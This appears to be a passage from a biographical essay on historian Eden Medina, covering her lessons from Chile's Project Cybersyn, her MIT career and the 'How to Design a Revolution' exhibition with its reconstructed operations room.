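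**Older technologies have value.** Chile had about fifty computers, most of them outdated. IBM had reduced its operations there, and its competitor Burroughs had closed its Chilean business. So the team used telex and a single mid-range computer, and collected only ten to twelve figures a day from each factory, far fewer than Soviet planners did. Medina connected this frugal use of technology with the environmental harm of modern computing, including the 29.4 million computers that Americans discarded in 2009. "And it worked," she wrote of the Chilean network. The telex network did work during the 1972 strike, but the factory warnings were slow and did not.

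**Privacy protection is necessary for decentralized control.** With so few figures, officials in Santiago could see very little of what happened inside a factory. Data was hard to collect in 1972, which limited what a government could know. Medina argued that because collecting it is now easy, designers have to set limits deliberately. Her example was openPDS, an MIT system that keeps a person's data in one place and gives each app only what it needs. A music service might get the last ten songs someone played, but not their whole listening history.

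Cybersyn offers little guidance on protecting information about individuals because its data described factories. Even its measure of worker satisfaction was just the percentage of workers who turned up that day. Medina also counted the managers' head start on fixing problems as a protection, but her own book had shown that it failed in practice.

Critics called Cybersyn too centralized in 1973, and in 1981 Werner Ulrich objected that the system, not the factory, determined what counted as an emergency. Medina replied in a note that Beer had wanted workers to help set the alert levels. She conceded that engineers and operations researchers had almost always set them, but pointed out that ten or twelve figures would reveal very little. This is a fair answer to the fear of surveillance, but it doesn't address Ulrich's objection about control.

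Algorithms should be open to public understanding and democratic control. Medina cited the legal scholar Sonja Starr's work on criminal sentencing, where software may use a defendant's gender, education, neighborhood and income to predict future crimes, often by a proprietary method that nobody outside the company can inspect. If Chilean workers had built Cybersyn's factory models, they would have understood how the system judged their factories. They didn't build the models, so Cybersyn suggests a way to make algorithms understandable but doesn't show whether it works. The case for opening up sentencing software is just as good without the Chilean example.

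Organizations matter more than technical fixes. Beer was frustrated that people saw Cybersyn as a collection of machines when he wanted to change how Chile managed its economy. Medina thought Beer would have disliked e-government projects that only put existing forms online. This is the lesson Cybersyn supports best, because so many of its troubles came from the organizations around it.

In Jacobin, Medina merged the lesson on transparency into the one on privacy and added a lesson on bias in design in its place. The operations room had seven chairs, an odd number so that votes couldn't tie, and no table, because the designers thought a table would encourage people to shuffle papers. Large armrest buttons replaced keyboards, which also suited officials who left typing to their female secretaries. Beer wrote that a keyboard would lead them to "insinuate a girl between themselves and the machinery",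 and that users could thump the buttons to make a point. In Kybernetes, Medina mentioned gender bias only briefly, among the system's faults, and left a more critical analysis for later work.

She ended the Kybernetes article by reversing O'Reilly's suggestion that law should behave more like an algorithm. She proposed making algorithms work more like law by paying attention to how people develop and adopt them, and by creating institutions to make sure that data collection doesn't violate civil rights. Cybersyn never had such institutions, so this proposal owes more to her interest in law than to the Chilean case.

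Medina has also served on the academic council of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and was then part of New York University. Indiana University Bloomington gives no dates for the appointment, but it can't have begun before the institute opened in 2017. Her two articles on algorithms are about data collection and automated decisions by governments and companies, and she didn't take a position on AI risk in either.

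## Return to MIT, the exhibition on Chilean design and the headship of the program

Medina returned to MIT on July 1, 2019, according to *Program in Science, Technology, and Society*, the program's annual report for 2019–20. She had finished her doctorate there fourteen years earlier and came back as an associate professor, the rank she had held at Indiana. In 2020–21 she was still the main advisor of two doctoral students in Bloomington.

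She taught three new courses in her first year. She taught two of them alone, an undergraduate course on computers and social change and a graduate course on the history and social study of computing. She taught the third, Data and Society, with Sarah Williams of the urban studies department, as part of a new undergraduate concentration in computing and society. The same year she published a chapter with Mark Carey on technology, expertise and the environment in Latin America. She also spoke in Milan on the history of facial recognition, which is related to her research on matching skulls with photographs.

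Medina became associate head of house at East Campus, an undergraduate residence. According to MIT's *Program In Science, Technology, and Society* for 2021–22, she offered a class in which residents and alumni could document its culture before students had to move out for renovations. Another of her classes, on science, technology and human rights, grew into a lecture series, with talks on subjects such as human rights archives and missing migrants at the US-Mexico border.

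### The Radcliffe fellowship

Medina spent 2020–21 on leave as the Rita E. Hauser Fellow at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study. Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute Announces 2020-2021 Fellows* reported that the institute chose 42 fellows from nearly 1,400 applicants and was planning a virtual year because of the pandemic. Her project was *Bones and Lives*, the book on forensic identification in Chile. MIT's *Program in Science, Technology, and Society* for 2020–21 records that she made progress on the manuscript and mentored three Harvard undergraduates in research.

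She also continued to talk about Cybersyn, including on *Project Cybersyn Shows All Tech is Political*, an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. She won a seed grant from MISTI, MIT's international program, for a project called "Designing a Revolution: Histories of Design and Political Change", which became the exhibition.

### What the exhibition argued

*How to Design a Revolution: The Chilean Road to Design* opened in September 2023, for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 coup, at the Centro Cultural La Moneda, the cultural center of the presidential palace in Santiago. Medina curated it with Hugo Palmarola, a designer with a doctorate in Latin American studies, and Pedro Ignacio Alonso, who heads a doctoral program in architecture. Palmarola and Alonso both teach at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile and won a Silver Lion together at the 2014 Venice Architecture Biennale.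 All three curators were born after the coup, between 1975 and 1977 (Medina in Bogotá in 1976), according to the biographies in Centro Cultural La Moneda's *How to Design a Revolution*.

The subtitle plays on "the Chilean road to socialism", the name for Allende's political program. The curators argued that design was part of that program rather than just an illustration of it. One of their examples is a spoon for measuring powdered milk. A government can hand out milk powder to improve child nutrition, but the milk nourishes a child properly only if it contains enough powder, which the spoon makes easy to measure. Other pieces include posters that asked people to volunteer their labor, a 1973 poster for the public health system, and plastic chairs for small children.

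The chairs came from the same office as the Cybersyn operations room. In *How to Manage a National Economy*, her chapter in the companion book, Medina explains that Flores, the engineer who brought Beer to Chile, was also president of the State Technology Institute (INTEC), where he created the country's first state industrial design group. He put it under Gui Bonsiepe, a German designer who had taught at the Ulm School of Design and moved to Chile when the school closed in 1968. The group developed nearly twenty products for Allende's government.

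This supports one of the curators' main ideas, that each object belongs to a "product community" and gets its significance from the people and other objects around it. Next to a child's chair from the same designers, the operations room looks less like a British consultant's extravagance and more like one of many jobs for a state that was trying to make its own goods and depend less on foreign technology.

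The exhibition also credited women who had received little recognition as designers and marked their work with purple labels. According to Barcelona City Council's *Design, technology, and revolution*, most of the team that turned Cybersyn's data into graphics were women.

The objects are good evidence of what designers and officials wanted, but much weaker evidence of what they achieved. In *Designing a revolution*, an article for MIT, Brindley (2023) asked Medina about the spoon and the posters. Medina answered carefully that they show what people did and how they were trying to bring about socialist transformation. The publicity for the Frankfurt showing, published as Artdaily's *Chile’s futuristic Cybersyn control room comes to Frankfurt in landmark design exhibition* (2026), goes further and presents the exhibits as proof that design can be a powerful tool for social change. To support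 that, the curators would need to know how many families received the spoon and whether their children ate better. The publicity also attributes the variety of Chilean design to democracy and asserts that such variety is possible only in a democracy, which three years in one country can't establish.

### Rebuilding the operations room

The largest exhibit was a full-scale reconstruction of the operations room, a 72-square-meter hexagon with seven fiberglass armchairs. The curators describe it as the first comprehensive and functional reconstruction of the room.

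They worked from an incomplete record. After the coup, Bonsiepe fled across the Andes with project documents hidden in the back of his car. The graphic designer Pepa Foncea burned books and papers that she thought might endanger her or her teammates. Most photographs show the room empty, so its scale is hard to judge. Medina singles out a picture of an unnamed woman sitting in one of the chairs because it gives a sense of how big everything was.

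The surviving documents were also inconsistent, partly because the designers had changed their minds. Early sketches show ten chairs around a shared control panel, a circular room with five chairs, and three chairs facing a row of screens. The designers settled on a hexagon because of the building they had to work in. Beer never gave them a clear list of requirements, and they had no earlier example to copy. Rodrigo Walker, one of the INTEC designers, told Medina that someone planning a movie theater at least knows what a movie theater looks like.

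Mariana González Medrano, an MIT architecture student who drew some of the early plans for the reconstruction, told Brindley that one of her biggest challenges was the gap between what the team had planned in the 1970s and what it had built. The two differed in small details that change how the whole room feels, such as the angle of the curved walls, the exact ceiling height and the points where things attached to the wall.

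The armrest buttons are one example of such a gap. The designers wanted them to stand 32 millimeters high and sink 20 millimeters when pressed. They couldn't get the parts, so the finished buttons were almost flush with the panel and moved only 3 millimeters. A chair rebuilt from the drawings would give visitors a deeper, more satisfying button press than the original did in 1973.

To help with these problems, the curators brought in four of the original designers: Bonsiepe, Walker, Foncea and Fernando Shultz. Walker and Shultz had been Bonsiepe's students before they followed him to INTEC. Barcelona City Council reports that original designers validated the result. They were probably the best check available, but they were recalling work from fifty years earlier and may well have remembered what they intended better than the compromises they made. Brindley doesn't record how the team settled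 individual cases.

Two MIT mechanical engineering graduates, Rihn Hong and Josh Noguera, recreated the logic and electronics and spent the summer of 2023 in Chile finishing them. In the original, a user pressed one of three square buttons to bring up a menu on the large top screen. The menu showed which combination of buttons in the second row called up a particular slide on one of the three smaller screens. A red light signaled that someone was using the system, and people in the other chairs could not change the slides until that person had finished. An attendant behind the wall looked after the projectors and talked to the room by intercom.

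Other parts of the room were even simpler. When a factory's managers could not solve a problem in time, the attendant stuck a strip of acrylic tape with the factory's name onto a panel of green, yellow and red blocks. The color showed how far up the management hierarchy the problem had gone. On another wall, a magnet board served as a low-tech stand-in for the economic simulator. Officials could move the magnets to think about how parts of the economy affected each other.

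Noguera told Brindley that he and Hong had to discuss what to leave out and how to balance historical accuracy against the visitor's experience. Medina judged the original interface difficult to navigate. In Barcelona, most visitors came in groups of ten and saw the screens run automatically. Only people on guided tours could operate the system.

The reconstruction probably works better than the original did. When Allende visited the original on December 31, 1972, he sat down and pushed the buttons, but the summer heat had made the electronics malfunction. "The projectors went crazy," Walker recalled, and the wrong slides came up. According to a later published account, Allende told the team that it would be good to have the room working and that they should keep going.

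A smoothly running room could mislead visitors about how much of Cybersyn had worked, and some of the publicity added to the risk. Barcelona City Council said that factory data "arrived directly at the operations room" and that the goal was to manage the economy "from the streets". Medina's research, however, describes hand-drawn slides and tape, and shows that ordinary workers had almost no part in the project.

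### Why build a room

Medina told Brindley that she built the room, as well as writing about it, to reach people who don't read academic history. Historians usually work through written texts, she said, but here she could invite the public to step inside. She was also pleased that her dissertation research had ended up in the presidential palace's cultural center on a major anniversary, and said that as a graduate student she "just wouldn't have believed" anyone who predicted it.

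Her second reason was that Cybersyn is easy to mistake for science fiction, and she wanted visitors to see that the room "isn't a fantasy, it was something that people built", with simple technology and under severe constraints. She thought this could help designers today who want to make better use of older machines. She had drawn the same lesson from the telex network in 2015, but the room may be a better example, since visitors can see how much the designers did with slide projectors.

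Another reason Alonso had was that the work taught the curators about the period. Someone building a hexagonal room, for example, has to find out or guess how high the ceiling was, which a historian can leave undecided when describing the room in print.

### From Santiago to Barcelona and Frankfurt

Sources disagree about when the exhibition closed in Santiago. Centro Cultural La Moneda, the host, gives its dates as September 8, 2023 to January 28, 2024, and Medina's chapter gives the same closing date. University of Illinois' *How to Design a Revolution*, a notice for a lecture by the curators, gives February 28. The host's date is safer, especially as Brindley also reported in October 2023 that the exhibition would close in January.

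The Santiago show had about 350 pieces. The cultural center called them original design pieces, but they included reproductions. Alissa Serfozo, an MIT architecture student, researched posters that the team then recreated for display, because many surviving copies are in private archives.

The exhibition ran at the Disseny Hub, Barcelona's design museum, from July 2 to November 16, 2025. The city added talks and workshops on technology and democracy, including one on designing a room where citizens could examine public data and another on what happens when AI makes government decisions.

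e-flux's *How to Design a Revolution*, an announcement from the Museum Angewandte Kunst in Frankfurt, gives the dates there as November 28, 2026 to March 7, 2027. World Design Capital 2026's *How to Design a Revolution* lists an opening event the evening before. The museum counts approximately 500 pieces, while the exhibition's page in World Design Capital 2026's *How to Design a Revolution* counts approximately 350. The lower figure may simply be left over from Santiago, because the Frankfurt museum added a section on clothing and textiles. The show covers 1,100 square meters there.

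In Santiago the cultural center's director, Regina Rodríguez Covarrubias, had praised the exhibition for looking "beyond the trauma of the civil-military coup" to the creativity that came before it. *Design in Chile unter Salvador Allende*, Meier's (2026) review for the German newspaper taz, calls the designs visionary but begins with the coup. On September 11, 1973, a poster exhibition was about to open at the Technical University in Santiago, and Allende and the musician Víctor Jara planned to attend. The posters were to start a nationwide campaign against a coup and civil war. Instead, tanks surrounded the presidential palace that morning, Allende shot himself there, and soldiers arrested Jara. His captors killed him within days.

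Meier's example supports the curators' case, because people who expected a coup and responded with posters clearly thought of design as a political tool. It also shows that design could do little against an army.

### The companion book

Lars Müller Publishers published the book of the same name in 2024, an illustrated collection of twelve articles edited by Palmarola, Medina and Alonso. Brindley reported plans for English and Spanish versions. Medina's MIT page lists the book under 2026, but the biography on that page gives 2024, and the list also puts *Beyond Imported Magic*, published in 2014, under 2026.

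In her own chapter, Medina places Cybersyn in the history of design. She notes that all four parts of the system count as design if the word means intelligent problem solving, but she concentrates on the operations room because it was the only part that involved professional designers. She sees the influence of Bonsiepe's Ulm training in the room's use of science and in its attempt at a local solution to an industrial problem. The room's chairs resemble Eero Saarinen's Tulip chair and have a control panel on one armrest and an ashtray and drink holder on the other. Many people have compared the room to a science fiction film, but the designers denied that influence and remembered looking at Italian furniture.

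The chapter ends with the coup, which Medina calls a rupture in Chilean design history because it stopped projects and broke up teams. Besides Cybersyn, Chile lost a young design profession that had been working for the state.

### Full professor and head of the program

MIT promoted Medina to full professor between October 2023, when Brindley called her an associate professor, and August 2025, when MIT SHASS called her a professor. The author note with her chapter from the 2024 book lists her as an associate professor, so the promotion probably came in 2024 or 2025.

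Before that, she was director of graduate studies for the doctoral program she had graduated from. An older MIT biography, from when she was an associate professor, lists the post. The anthropologist Graham Jones held it from July 2020 until at least the summer of 2022, so she must have taken over after that. The director works with students' advisors on matters such as deadlines for exams and dissertation proposals. In 2022 the program received 287 applications for a class of five.

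Medina became head of the Program in Science, Technology, and Society for the 2025–26 academic year. The annual reports of earlier heads indicate what the job involves. Deborah Fitzgerald, acting head in 2021–22, attended weekly meetings of the school's council and led faculty discussions of policies and practices. Her predecessor, Jennifer Light, reviewed the curriculum to improve its treatment of race and inequality, and adapted the program's activities to the pandemic. Both continued their own research while leading the program.

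The head is responsible for a program that awards doctoral degrees, teaches hundreds of undergraduates a year and houses the Knight Science Journalism fellowships. The fellowship program publishes Undark, the magazine that reported on the Patio 29 identifications in 2025. The catalog lists fourteen other active faculty members, including David Mindell, Medina's dissertation advisor.
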